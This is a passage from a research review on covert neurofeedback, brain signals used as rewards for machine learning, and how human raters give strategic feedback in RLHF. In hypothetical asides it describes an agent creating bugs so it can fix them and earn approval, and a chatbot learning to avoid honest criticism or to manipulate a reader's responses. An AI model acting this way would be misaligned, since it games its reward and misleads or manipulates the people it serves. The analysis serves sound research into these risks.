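A later covert experiment found clearer learning. In *Direct modulation of aberrant brain network connectivity through real-time NeuroFeedback*, Ramot, Kimmich and colleagues (2017) told 17 autistic people that the task was a puzzle in which they had to uncover a hidden picture. A piece appeared whenever activity in two brain regions moved in one direction and activity in a third moved in the other. After four days, 15 of the 17 had changed in the rewarded direction on a measure that combined all three regions. Only four of ten non-autistic participants did so, but they trained on a different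 combination, which ran against the usual pattern in their brains, so the comparison can't show whether the difference came from the people or the task.

### Whether participants really did not know

Researchers often call this kind of learning implicit or unconscious. Muñoz-Moldes and Cleeremans (2020), in *Delineating implicit and explicit processes in neurofeedback learning*, object that these labels cover very different situations. A participant may or may not know three things: that she can influence the feedback, that she does so through her brain activity, and how to change it. The experiments compare on these three points as follows.

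| Experiment | Knew they could influence the feedback | Knew that brain activity drove it | Had a suggested strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulzer's midbrain training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shibata and colleagues, faces | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cortese and colleagues, confidence | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ramot and colleagues, puzzle | Yes | No | No |
| Ramot and colleagues, sounds | No | No | No |

People in the face experiment were thus consciously trying to reach a goal, but they did not know that a large disk meant liking or disliking. The claim that they learned unconsciously is safe only if it means that they did not know this.

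Even this narrower claim depends on how the experimenters checked. Muñoz-Moldes and Cleeremans point out that people interviewed at the end of an experiment may have forgotten what they noticed or not think it worth mentioning. One participant in the puzzle experiment said that breathing and blinking in different rhythms had helped the most. He misunderstood the puzzle, but he was consciously testing strategies.

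Asking people to guess their group is a better check, but in a small sample it can miss that some of them knew. Suppose 8 of the 24 people in the face experiment had worked out their group and the other 16 guessed. About half of those 16 would guess correctly, making about 16 correct answers in all. Since 24 coin tosses produce at least 16 heads about 8% of the time, this result would usually be judged consistent with chance.

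Guessing the purpose would not easily explain the face results on its own, though, because the participants who had guessed it would also have needed a reason to change their ratings of the trained faces but not the baseline faces. Most participants probably did not know what they were learning, but there are too few data to show that nobody did.

Muñoz-Moldes and Cleeremans cite a systematic review that gives some reason for caution, since it found no evidence that people learn to fear a signal unless they know what it predicts. They recommend asking participants about their performance on each training trial. In *Online self-evaluation of fMRI-based neurofeedback performance* (2024), Muñoz-Moldes, Tursic and colleagues did this with people who knew they were controlling a movement-related brain area, asking them to predict how well they had done and say how sure they were.

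### Later trials and failures

In *Modulating subjective pain perception with decoded Montreal Neurological Institute-space neurofeedback*, Berman, Cushing and colleagues (2024) tried to change people's ratings of pain. They rewarded nine people for reducing a brain pattern that predicts pain and seven for increasing it. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew who was in which group. *Conducting Decoded Neurofeedback Studies*, a guide to the method, also stresses the advantage of this blinding. The nine learned to reduce the pattern, and those who reduced it more reported less pain from a hot probe. The seven did not learn to increase it.

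The trial therefore reproduced only half of the design that had made the face experiment persuasive. It also failed to link the change to a particular image. Participants had watched moving dots during training, but seeing the dots again did not significantly change how much the probe hurt. In the face experiment, participants' liking had changed for the trained faces but not for the untrained ones.

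When asked, 8 of the 9 people in the decrease group and 6 of the 7 in the increase group thought they had been learning to reduce pain-related activity. Berman and colleagues argue that expectation is therefore unlikely to explain the results, because it was the same in both groups. But the same belief could still have affected the groups differently, since thoughts of relief might have earned money in one group and lost it in the other.

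*A double-blind trial of decoded neurofeedback intervention for specific phobias* (Cushing, Lau and colleagues, 2024) studied people who feared at least two kinds of animal. The researchers rewarded the brain pattern for one animal, such as spiders, and used another as a comparison. Participants could not tell which animal the training had targeted. Afterwards, the response of the amygdala, a region involved in reactions to threat, had fallen more for the trained animal than for the other. Self-reported fear did not change significantly for either animal, as the researchers had predicted before the trial.

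Overt training can produce a similar gap between brain signal and outcome. In *Amygdala downregulation training using fMRI neurofeedback in post-traumatic stress disorder*, patients who received real feedback gained more control over the amygdala than patients who received sham feedback, but their symptoms did not improve significantly more. A change in a brain signal therefore does not necessarily come with a change in the person's judgement.

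All the samples are small. The phobia trial analysed 18 people instead of the planned 30 because the pandemic interrupted recruitment. Small experiments also tend to overstate the effects they detect, so the size of the change in the face experiment is less certain than its direction. *DecNefLab* (Olza, Santana and Soto, 2025) attributes the field's slow progress partly to the cost of experiments and differences in how well people learn. It offers a computer simulation in which researchers can try out designs first.

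The main results also come from overlapping teams. Mitsuo Kawato, a neuroscientist in Kyoto, is an author of the face, confidence, pain and phobia papers and the named inventor on related patents. This makes independent replication more valuable, though it is no reason to reject the findings.

Larger trials are on the way for clinical uses. In October 2025, Decentrialz's *Unconscious Reduction of Fear Through Decoded Neuro-Reinforcement*, a registry listing for a phobia trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave a target of 60 participants. Chiba, Ide and colleagues' *PTSD therapy with fMRI-decoded neurofeedback bypassing conscious exposure* describes a plan for a placebo-controlled trial in people with post-traumatic stress disorder. Neither trial would directly test whether the face result can be replicated.

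### The argument about misuse

Furnari, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Neurofeedback*, warn that companies or political campaigns could use such training to influence what people buy or how they vote. They argue that the training is precise enough to change ratings of the trained faces without affecting others, that it can be covert, and that some effects of neurofeedback last for weeks or months. They are especially worried about politics, since a candidate's looks may affect how people vote.

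Existing US law offers only partial protection. Regulators can act against unfair commercial practices, and people cannot reasonably avoid an influence they do not know about. But if the training works, the buyer wants the product, so she has little reason to complain, and a court may struggle to find that she was harmed. Human feedback raises the same difficulty, because a person whose response function has changed can give a sincere rating and have nothing to report.

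The three features are real, but Furnari and colleagues combine them from different experiments. The face experiment measured liking 20 minutes after training, so it does not show that the change would last until an election. Longer-lasting effects were found in other kinds of learning, such as a learned link between a colour and the angle of a line, which lasted three to five months. The experiment that hid from participants that they were receiving neurofeedback at all did not measure preferences.

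Large-scale misuse would also need equipment that people could use at home. Furnari and colleagues point to a system that estimates amygdala activity from scalp electrodes, which US regulators have approved for treating post-traumatic stress disorder. In *Improving interference control without conflict exposure*, Zeng, Xing and colleagues (2025) used near-infrared light shone through the scalp for decoded neurofeedback. But this light reaches only the outer part of the brain, and much of the cingulate cortex lies deeper. Nobody has yet shown that cheap equipment can detect the pattern for liking a face.

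Furnari and colleagues propose a larger version of the face experiment to test whether telling people its purpose would help them correct for the effect. One group would learn nothing about the purpose, a second would learn it before training, and a third after training but before rating the faces again. The training would aim to raise each person's liking for some faces and lower it for others, leaving the rest untrained. If the effect disappeared in the third group, people could apparently correct for an induced response once they knew about it. If it remained, telling raters that their standards had shifted would not be enough to reverse the shift.

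### What brain access made possible

The face experiment is good but small-scale evidence that a reward can change a person's evaluation when the reward depends on the right thing. It does not show that a chatbot could do the same. The experimenters had a decoder fitted to 240 of each participant's ratings and took a new brain reading every 20 seconds, so they could reward a moment of liking or disliking that the participant had not expressed and may not have noticed.

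The chatbot that reviews the job applicant's letter receives only her text and button presses, so it can't reward a brief feeling of approval that she doesn't express. It can reward a thumbs-up, but she may then learn to press the button more often without liking the answers any better.

Preferences can also change by simpler means than neurofeedback. Repeated viewing can make a face more attractive, so Shibata and colleagues needed to rule it out. Salomon, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues, in *Enhanced striatal and prefrontal activity is associated with individual differences*, studied changes in liking for faces that involved no reinforcement. A system without a scanner might be able to use methods like these. Experiments would need to test whether it can shift people's judgements when it has access only to their behaviour.

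## Brain responses used as a reward for machines

In neurofeedback, an experimenter rewards a person for her brain activity, but brain activity can also serve as the reward for a machine that is learning. Such systems usually rely on a *passive brain-computer interface*, which reads activity that the user is not trying to send as a command. For example, software might detect a wheelchair user's brain response to a wrong turn and make such turns rarer. With an active interface, she would send commands deliberately, for example by imagining moving her left hand to turn the wheelchair left.

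Most of these systems use electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. EEG tracks this activity to the millisecond, so software can match a response to the event that caused it.

### A cursor that learned from the people watching it

In *Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control based on medial prefrontal cortex activity* (2016), Zander, Krol and colleagues showed people a 4 × 4 grid with a target in one corner and a cursor near the opposite corner. Every three seconds the cursor jumped to a neighbouring point, in one of up to eight directions. Participants pressed one of two keys to indicate whether each jump was acceptable for reaching the target. The program logged the key presses but did not use them.

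For the first 600 jumps, the cursor moved at random. The team used the EEG from this stage to train a classifier for each person. Each classifier learned to distinguish responses to jumps straight towards the target from responses to jumps at least 135 degrees off course. It used the signal from 64 electrodes between 50 and 450 milliseconds after each jump. The cursor then began to learn in a four-step loop.

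1. The cursor jumps in a direction drawn from a set of probabilities.
2. The jump evokes a response in the participant's brain.
3. The classifier labels the response "correct" or "incorrect".
4. The label raises or lowers the probability that the cursor will jump in that direction again.

Suppose, as a simplification, that all eight directions start with a weight of 1 and that a "correct" label doubles the weight of the direction just taken. Each direction then starts with a probability of 1/8, or 12.5%. After one jump to the south-west with a "correct" label, the probability of that direction rises to 2/9, or 22%. After another, it rises to 4/11, or 36%.

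The cursor can learn even if many labels are wrong, because random errors partly cancel out. If each label is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of three labels is right 78% of the time. If the classifier always erred in the same direction, its errors would not cancel out.

Nineteen people took part, and 16 went on to the stage in which the cursor learned. On the small grid, the cursor typically needed 27 jumps to reach the target when it moved at random, 13 with brain feedback and 10 in a simulation with perfect feedback. Brain feedback closed 82% of the gap between random movement and perfect feedback. On a 6 × 6 grid, which the team had not used to train the classifier, the corresponding numbers of jumps were 90, 23 and 14, and brain feedback closed 88% of the gap.

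The participants did not know that they were steering, so they could not have responded strategically. However, they had been asked to judge every jump and report their judgement by pressing a key. The experiment shows that software can read an evaluation that a person is already making on request. Someone who was only watching, or whose attention had wandered, might not have produced the same response.

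### Error-related potentials as rewards for robots

An *error-related potential* is a brief electrical brain response that follows an event a person perceives as an error. It could be useful in robotics because many robots learn from sparse rewards, which arrive only when the robot completes its task. An untrained robot almost never succeeds by chance, so it has little to learn from. A brain response to each bad movement would provide feedback before the task is complete.

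In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) used brain responses to train a simulated robot arm to pick up a can and carry it past obstacles. A decoder estimated the probability p that a person had perceived an error, and the arm received a reward of 1 − p in addition to the task rewards. By the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts, compared with none using the sparse task reward alone and 54% using a detailed reward written by engineers. The decoder's accuracy was between 70% and 90% for most people.

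However, the EEG replayed during training came from an older dataset of 12 people who had watched a robot in a different experiment. The result suggests that a learning algorithm can tolerate a reward as noisy as decoded EEG, but it does not show that people's responses to this arm would have guided it well, because nobody watched the arm.

A follow-up with the same recordings, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, varied the weight α given to the brain signal:

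total reward = task reward + α × (0.5 − p)

If the decoder is 80% sure that the person saw an error and α is 0.3, the arm loses 0.09. The success rate was 22% without the brain signal and 37% with a weight of 0.3, but only 14% with a weight of 0.5. The arm also had the fewest collisions at 0.5, the highest weight. An arm that hardly moves makes few visible errors, and Kim and colleagues suggest that this one had become too cautious.

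No weight is generally safe. In *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, a master's thesis on the original version of the system, Kim (2025) compared weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 and got the best results with 0.7. The two versions used different reward formulas and training lengths, and success rates varied widely between runs.

### Blood flow, driving and image generation

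Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), an alternative to EEG, shines light through the forehead and measures changes in blood flow at the front of the brain. It tolerates movement better than EEG, but its signal lags by five to seven seconds, so it is harder to tell which event caused a response.

*Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025) proposes NEURO-LOOP, a system that would train machines on fNIRS signals. The team recorded 25 people who watched or controlled a robot arm, a lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird. In the watching condition, the software made the machine start failing at random moments. The team then used classifiers to predict from the blood-flow signal how well the machine was performing. The average F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses, was 67% for two levels of performance (chance was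 50%) and 46% for three levels (chance was 33%).

These scores came from classifiers trained on data from the same people. With new people, the two-level classifiers scored 44% to 54%, which is about chance. Calibrating them with a fifth of the new person's data raised this to 52% to 57%. Santaniello and colleagues have not yet trained a machine on the signals.

Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, used brain responses to train a self-driving program in simulation, although no person took part in that training. They first recorded EEG from people in a virtual-reality driving simulator, behind a car that kept braking without warning. Sudden braking can evoke a P3, a positive peak in the EEG about 300 to 500 milliseconds after an unexpected event. They recruited 32 people and analysed data from 20, leaving out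 those who felt sick or did not engage with the task. They then trained a network to predict from images of the road whether a driver would have a strong response, and used the prediction as a penalty when training the program, alongside penalties for collisions and idling. The program became better at avoiding collisions.

*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses brain responses to adjust a system's outputs while a person is using it. Ten participants each looked at 130 AI-generated images with the requests that produced them and rated each image as satisfying or not. A decoder predicted these ratings from the EEG with 80.68% accuracy. The team then built a loop in which a user looks at an image and the decoder estimates whether she is satisfied. If the decoder estimates that she isn't, a second AI model criticises the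 image and rewrites the request, up to five times. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the image generator, the share of images that users found satisfying rose from 65% to 92%.

Zhang and colleagues compared the final images with the first ones, which doesn't isolate the contribution of the brain signal. The critic is given the image and instructed to fix whatever doesn't match the request, so several rounds of corrections would probably help without any EEG. To find out what the EEG adds, the team would need to compare the loop with one that makes the same number of corrections at random or on every image.

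The decoder also used EEG from the two seconds that ended 0.3 seconds before the participant pressed a button. The researchers hope to help people who cannot speak or move, but these users could not press a button to mark when they made a judgement.

### Brain recordings and language models

Harada and Oseki (2025) asked in *Cognitive Feedback* whether EEG could replace ratings in training a language model. They used existing recordings of 12 people reading about 400 sentences from film reviews. A decoder received two sentences and had to pick the preferred one, so guessing would be right half the time.

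| Decoder's input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text alone | 79.3% |
| Text and EEG | 82.9% |
| Text and random noise | 75.4% |

The noise condition tests whether the decoder does better just because it has more numbers to work with. The decoder did worse with noise, so the gain of 3.6 percentage points over text alone suggests that the EEG contained useful information. The gain was 2.5 points with a second decoder. Recordings shuffled between sentences would be a stricter control than noise because they would keep the structure of real EEG and remove only its link to the sentence.

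Harada and Oseki built the "preferences" from the sentences' sentiment labels, counting a positive sentence as better than a neutral or negative one, and did not measure what the readers preferred. The readers had to work out the sentiment of each sentence and never compared two. A reader who enjoyed a witty attack on a bad film would still have counted as preferring bland praise. The EEG therefore helped the decoder identify positive sentences, which are not necessarily the ones people like.

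The decoder's choices were still usable for training. Harada and Oseki used them to train GPT-2, a small, old language model, to write more positive film reviews, and it did about as well as when trained on explicit human labels. Given the scornful opening "Do we really need a 77-minute film to tell us", the trained model continued with praise. Making every review positive is a reasonable test of the method, but it would not make the reviews useful to readers.

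### The case for signals that people do not choose

Before the job applicant presses thumbs-up, she may think about being polite, how the company will use her rating, or whether the answer is worth the effort of a click. Any of these thoughts can make her rating differ from her opinion. An involuntary brain response might avoid this problem. In the cursor experiment, the response peaked about 180 milliseconds after the jump, which leaves little time for calculation. Zander and colleagues argue that reading such responses directly also spares people the work of resolving competing considerations and turning the result into a command.

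Brain responses could also provide more detail than a thumbs-up, which rates a whole answer. EEG could show which sentence bothered the applicant. The brain response in the cursor experiment was graded. The classifier had learned only from very good and very bad jumps, but its output also varied with the angle of the jumps in between.

Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, makes the most developed proposal, *reinforcement learning from human brain*. Donoso, who works at the company Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, argues that text and ratings capture only a small part of what goes on in the brain, and that recordings could reveal values, hesitations and effort that people do not express. Some valuation processes are automatic, which in Donoso's view gives them a degree of objectivity that ratings lack. The proposal keeps ratings and adds a brain signal to the usual RLHF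 objective:

objective = rating score + α × brain value − β × distance from the starting model

The brain value comes from regions involved in reward and valuation. Suppose answer A has a rating score of 2.0 and a brain value of 0.2, while answer B has 1.5 for both, and the two answers are equally close to the starting model. If α, the weight on the brain value, is zero, training favours A. With a modest α of 0.5, A gets 2.1 and B gets 2.25, so training favours B even though people said they preferred A.

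Donoso also suggests more modest uses. Signs of confidence could be used to give more weight to ratings that people were sure of, and signs of surprise to pick out answers that deserve a closer look. The brain signal would then help to interpret ratings rather than compete with them.

In practice, developers could not record a brain response to every answer a model writes during training. They would need a second model to predict these responses, just as RLHF uses a reward model to predict ratings. Training could then favour answers that the predictor scores too highly. Donoso offers a theoretical framework but no experiment, and says the framework would need dedicated trials before use.

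The idea predates this proposal. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, a summary of a meeting of 16 researchers, lists brain-derived reward signals among six ways neurotechnology might help align AI with human values. One version would measure well-being through brain interfaces used by much of humanity. In another, an AI would test people's responses to actions it had not yet taken.

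The strongest argument for using brain responses concerns sincerity. An involuntary response leaves no room for politeness or tactics, so it may be closer to what the applicant thinks at that moment. But it also leaves her no chance to check her first impression, which can be wrong. If she believes the chatbot's false claim about the word limit, she perceives no error for her brain to respond to. A rating given after she has looked up the claim would be a better guide.

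### Value, surprise and salience

Even a sincere response may reflect something other than quality. *Value* is how good an output is for the person, *surprise* is how far it departs from what she expected, and *salience* is how strongly it attracts her attention. Low value often coincides with high surprise and salience, because errors tend to be unexpected and noticeable. But a brilliant suggestion can also surprise the applicant, and dull advice she is getting for the tenth time has little value without being surprising.

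Most of the decoders cannot settle which of the three they read, because their training data did not include the person's own evaluation.

| System | What the decoder learned to predict | Did live brain responses guide the machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor (Zander and colleagues) | Whether a jump led towards a target set by the experimenters | Yes |
| Robot arm (Kim and colleagues) | Whether a robot in an earlier experiment had made an error | No |
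| NEURO-LOOP (Santaniello and colleagues) | How well the machine was performing | No |
| Driving (Zhuang and colleagues) | How strongly a driver responds to a road scene | No |
| Images (Zhang and colleagues) | The participant's own rating | Yes |
| Film reviews (Harada and Oseki) | The sentiment label of a sentence | No |

The cursor experiment offers some evidence against simple visual salience as the explanation for the brain response. A jump to the left was good when the target was on the left and bad when it was on the right, so the look of the jump cannot explain the response. But the experiment does not separate value from surprise. Zander and colleagues suggest that participants kept expecting the cursor to move towards the target, in which case every bad jump was also unexpected.

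Members of the same team later studied part of this question. DFG's final project report, *The Reality and Limitations of Implicit Control based on Passive Brain-Computer Interfacing*, lists a 2019 paper on salience and valence (whether something is good or bad) in cursor control, subtitled "first indications of separate cortical processes". If the two processes are separate, engineers might be able to train a decoder on valence alone.

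NEURO-LOOP has a clearer problem with salience. When the robot arm performed at its worst, it moved abruptly and sometimes dropped or threw the block. Those movements would catch a participant's attention whatever she thought of the performance. When the arm was suboptimal, it moved smoothly to the wrong place. Some of the difference in the blood-flow signal between these two performance levels may therefore reflect the startling movements.

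The driving system explicitly uses surprise as its signal. A P3 can follow an unexpected event even when the event is unrelated to the person's task, and participants were responding to another car's braking, not to the self-driving program. Penalising predicted surprise makes sense on the road, because a driver with enough distance to the car in front has less reason to be startled. If the same signal were used to reward a chatbot, it would penalise surprisingly good suggestions as well as mistakes.

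Researchers could separate the three by presenting outputs that are equally unexpected, some better than expected and some worse. If the response is the same in both cases, it tracks surprise. They could also add irrelevant changes, such as a flash or a loud sound, to measure the effect of salience. Donoso proposes recording brain regions linked to novelty and salience so that training can take account of them. But, as Donoso acknowledges, a single region usually takes part in several mental processes, so activity there does not prove which of them occurred.

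### Fading responses and shifting expectations

A response that depends on surprise should weaken as people get used to what a machine does. Suppose the response is proportional to how far an answer falls short of what a user expects, and each answer moves her expectation a fifth of the way towards the quality she received. She expects answers worth 7 out of 10 and keeps getting answers worth 4. The shortfall is 3 for the first answer, 2.4 for the second, 1.9 for the third and 0.4 by the tenth. The weakening brain signal would suggest steady improvement even though the quality of the answers had not changed.

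A user's expectations can also rise. After months of praise from a chatbot, honest criticism would come as a large surprise, and a system that penalises surprise would train the chatbot to avoid criticising her. Her response would be involuntary, but the chatbot's earlier praise would still have induced it. In this respect, a signal based on expectations may be more sensitive to the machine's past behaviour than a considered rating.

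How quickly this happens in practice is unknown. In the cursor experiment, the classifier still worked after about 40 minutes, since brain feedback closed 88% of the gap in the last block. But the cursor learned from live responses for only about 12 of those minutes. Zhang's system allowed at most five corrections per image, and the conditions in the NEURO-LOOP study lasted two to five minutes each. Some participants told Santaniello and colleagues that watching the machine play was boring, which may have weakened the signal even in that time.

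The field lacks long closed-loop studies, in which a machine learns from the same people's brain responses for weeks or months while researchers regularly check whether those responses still match the people's considered judgements. Longer training runs in the robot and driving projects would not fill this gap, because these projects replay or predict responses, and the people in their data never react to what the machine has learned. Kim names live EEG recording as future work.

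### Whether users could learn to shape the signal

DFG's project report states that people have very little control over their emotional states and cannot prevent a computer from detecting them. This is a reasonable warning about privacy, but people can still manipulate the signals strategically, since volunteers in the midbrain experiments could raise reward-related activity by thinking of something pleasant.

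Error responses may be even easier to influence deliberately, because what counts as an error depends on the person's goal, and people can change their goals. If a participant had known how the cursor worked, she might have pretended that the target was in a different corner. Jumps towards that corner would then have looked right to her, and her brain might have responded as if they were correct. Nobody in the experiment had a reason to try this. A person could also interfere with the signal by looking away, blinking or tensing her muscles.

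Users may also learn without intending to. When a participant's brain activity helps to move the cursor towards the target, as she wants, the jump rewards whatever activity preceded it. Covert neurofeedback works the same way. Over a long enough period, a passive interface could therefore condition its user while the machine learned from her.

Such learning would be fairly harmless with the cursor. It would strengthen brain activity that moves the cursor to the target, although the signal would slowly change from an evaluation into a command. With a chatbot, the activity that leads to pleasing answers might be unrelated to their quality. Researchers could detect the change by repeating the calibration with random jumps after weeks of use. If the same jump evoked a different response in a person whose goal had not changed, her response function would have shifted.

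Zander and colleagues write that users should always have full information about the goals and actions of a system that uses their brain responses. But their own participants did not know about the system, so they could not respond strategically. Developers should tell people how their brain responses affect a machine, but doing so removes this protection against strategic responses.

### Choosing outputs to learn about a person

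In the cursor experiment, each jump moved the cursor and also tested where the participant wanted it to go. Zander and colleagues suggest that a more advanced system could choose its outputs to test what a person wants. In this approach, called *cognitive probing*, a machine chooses outputs to elicit informative brain responses, uses the responses to update its model of the person, and then uses the model to choose the next output.

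Suppose the cursor is in the middle of the bottom row, and the target is equally likely to be in the top left or top right corner. A jump straight up brings the cursor closer to both corners, so the participant will probably approve, and the system learns almost nothing about which corner holds the target. A jump to the right brings it closer to only the top right corner. If the decoder is 80% accurate and labels the response to this jump "correct", the probability that the target is on the right rises from 50% to 80%.

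A probing system would make the cursor jump right, because the response would be informative even though the move has an even chance of being bad. A system that chose each output for its immediate reward would make the cursor jump up. The two goals can be combined, because information gained now helps the cursor get approval later, but they lead to different outputs whenever the system can already predict a good response with confidence.

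The difference matters more when the outputs can change the person. Zander and colleagues imagine an electronic book that adapts its story to the reader's emotional responses without her having to know. A probing version might insert a short romantic scene to test whether she likes romance, and would not need to repeat it once that was established. A version that chose scenes for reward would keep using whatever raised the signal. If cliffhangers produced strong responses, it would add more of them. If romance produced strong responses only in readers who had become attached to a character, building that attachment first would increase its reward.

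Probing also has dangers. A sequence of well-chosen scenes could reveal things about the reader that she would never have told anyone, and she might not notice that she was being probed. DFG's report warns that probing makes such systems more autonomous, and that growing autonomy may threaten people's agency. Probes can also change the reader by accident, since she still reads the scenes meant to measure her taste. But a system designed only to learn her taste gains nothing from changing it in a particular direction, whereas a system rewarded by her responses gains from any change that makes them stronger.

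## Teachers and raters who choose feedback for its effect

The people who watched the cursor did not know that their reactions steered it. A dog owner, by contrast, gives a biscuit to influence what the dog does next time. This kind of strategic feedback is ordinary, and people who train machines by reward and punishment behave in much the same way. People who rate a language model's answers may also choose their feedback for its effect, though this does not always benefit anyone else.

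### Rewards as messages

The owner can use biscuits as incentives, arranged so that a dog that wants as many as possible will end up doing the task, or as messages, so that a biscuit means "that was the right move". Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, designed a task in which the two methods call for different feedback.

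A virtual dog stands in the bottom left corner of a 3 × 3 grid. It should follow a four-step path to a house in the top right corner and keep off four garden tiles. After each step, the participant responds on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

Suppose an owner gives a dog 1 point for each step along a four-step path home and −0.5 for each step back. A dog that walks straight home earns 4. If it has ten steps, it can earn 5.5 by first going forward and back three times, and with no time limit it would earn the most by never going home. Ho and colleagues call such a loop a *positive reward cycle*. The loop ruins the training if the dog tries to maximise its total reward, but does no harm if the dog treats each reward as a comment on its last step, because it then learns that forward is right and back is wrong.

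In the first experiment, 39 people judged 24 single steps, each taken by a different dog. They also said which mixtures of reward and punishment they thought a dog would like. Most thought, for example, that a dog would prefer two scoldings and two praises to nothing. Judging by these answers, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop that a dog would want to repeat. Results were similar when the scale was relabelled, with loops in the responses of 36 of 40 people who could use only physical rewards and punishments, such as rubs and taps, and 35 of 40 who could use only words.

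Ho and colleagues tested whether people give generous rewards at first and reduce them once the dog has learned, using a dog programmed to improve regardless of what the participant did. Rewards for correct steps along the path did fall, but they were still about 0.4 after a week of perfect performance. By then, the total reward from the largest loop was no longer significantly above zero, so participants had slowly removed some of the problem.

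The strongest evidence comes from three further experiments, each with 180 people, in which the learner actually learned. Some participants trained an algorithm that maximised reward, and others trained one that treated each reward as a clue to what the teacher wanted. Participants taught the second kind the whole task, but the reward-maximising learners mostly learned to stay on the path, where they collected rewards without going into the house. The task was possible, because simulated teachers who used rewards as incentives could train every one of these algorithms. But the participants did not cut the rewards that the learners were exploiting, and in one experiment they gave slightly more reward to the algorithms that were best at exploiting it. Results were similar when the learner was presented as a four-year-old boy instead of a dog.

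These experiments are better evidence that people don't use feedback as reinforcement than that they use it as communication in the strict sense. In the first, 15 people followed the pattern Ho and colleagues had predicted, rewarding correct steps and punishing wrong ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even a backward one, which neither theory predicts. Participants had only ten short game days with the learners, and they knew the dogs and children were virtual. A professional dog trainer might have noticed the loops and adapted.

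In the experiments in *Punishment*, people expected a punishment to work equally well whether it left the offender worse off or only conveyed a message.

The usual RLHF loop treats feedback as a reward to maximise. This matters little when a chatbot writes one answer to one request because, as Ho and colleagues point out, treating feedback as reward and treating it as communication lead to the same prediction when the learner only has to choose one of several actions. Problems arise in tasks that take many steps. If a user approved every bug that a software agent fixed, an agent that maximised approval would do best to introduce bugs so that it could fix them.

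### Praise for doing better than usual

A teacher's feedback can also depend on how the learner has been behaving. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) had people train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden cells. In the first two rounds, the dog crossed the forbidden cells, took a detour around them or took the best route, depending on which group the participant was in. In the third round, every dog took the detour, and the team compared the feedback participants gave for its first step, on a scale from −50 to 50.

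| The dog's earlier behaviour | Average response to the same step |
|---|---|
| Crossed the forbidden cells | +9.8 |
| Took the detour | −18.3 |
| Took the best route | −10.8 |

The step was identical in all three groups, but people tended to reward it when it was an improvement and punish it when it was not. Their feedback therefore depended on what the learner had done before, which the standard model of feedback leaves out.

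MacGlashan and colleagues describe such feedback with the *advantage function*, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning. It is the value of an action minus the average value of what the learner currently does in that situation:

advantage = value of this action − value of usual behaviour

Suppose the best route is worth 10 to the trainer, the detour 6 and the forbidden route 2. Early on, the dog takes the forbidden route 80% of the time and the detour 20%. Its usual behaviour is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.8, so it gets feedback of 6 − 2.8 = +3.2 for taking the detour. Later, the dog takes the best route 90% of the time and the detour 10%. Its usual behaviour is now worth 9.6, so it gets −3.6 for the detour and only +0.4 for the best route. Once the dog always takes the best route, the feedback for it falls to zero.

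Average feedback is zero at both stages. In the early stage, for example, it is 0.8 × (−0.8) + 0.2 × 3.2 = 0. The value of the dog's behaviour rose from 2.8 to 9.6, but a developer who tracked average ratings would see no progress.

The algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea, COACH, uses the feedback directly to adjust the learner's habits:

change in habits = learning rate × feedback × direction that makes the last action more likely

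With a learning rate of 0.1, the update is 0.32 towards repeating the early detour and 0.36 away from repeating the late one. Feedback of zero changes nothing. If trainers respond according to the advantage function, this procedure settles on behaviour that no small change would improve. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves convergence for a variant that also assigns credit to earlier actions.

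An earlier algorithm, TAMER, treats each reward as an estimate of how good the action is, so a small reward can make a good action less likely. MacGlashan and colleagues used it to train a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, giving many quick rewards that added up to a large one. They also trained it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but when they gave it one more small reward, it drove off. Suppose TAMER had valued staying at 10 and driving at 4. A single reward of 1 counts as evidence that staying is worth only 1, which can lower the estimate for staying below 4. With COACH, any positive reward makes staying more likely.

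COACH also learned all five behaviours that the team tried on the robot, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. However, the trainer was one of the paper's authors, who knew how COACH worked and deliberately gave the kind of feedback it was designed for. Ordinary users might get worse results.

The advantage function also fits the dog experiment only roughly. A dog that had always taken the detour was doing no better or worse than usual, so its feedback should have been near zero. Instead, it received the most negative feedback of the three dogs, although the difference from the dog that had taken the best route was not significant. Perhaps trainers compared the dog with the goal as well as with its past behaviour, or lost patience when it failed to improve.

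The experiment also does not show why people rewarded the improvement. A trainer may have known that the detour was second-best and rewarded it to encourage the dog, which would make her feedback strategic. Or two rounds of terrible behaviour may have lowered her standards so that the detour looked good to her, which would make it induced. An algorithm that only needs to improve the dog's behaviour can treat the two cases alike. But a strategic trainer still wants the best route, while one whose standards have dropped may be satisfied with the detour.

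### Training raters to follow a formula

COACH adapts the algorithm to the way people give feedback, but developers can also influence how people give it. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get raters to choose the way a learning algorithm assumes they do.

The participants watched pairs of short routes in a delivery game and picked one of each pair. The vehicle lost points for moving, gained them for collecting coins and got 50 for reaching its destination. People can sensibly compare unfinished routes in at least two ways. They can compare the scores so far, as most RLHF algorithms assume they do, or they can compare *regret*, the number of points the driver has given up by not making the best available decisions.

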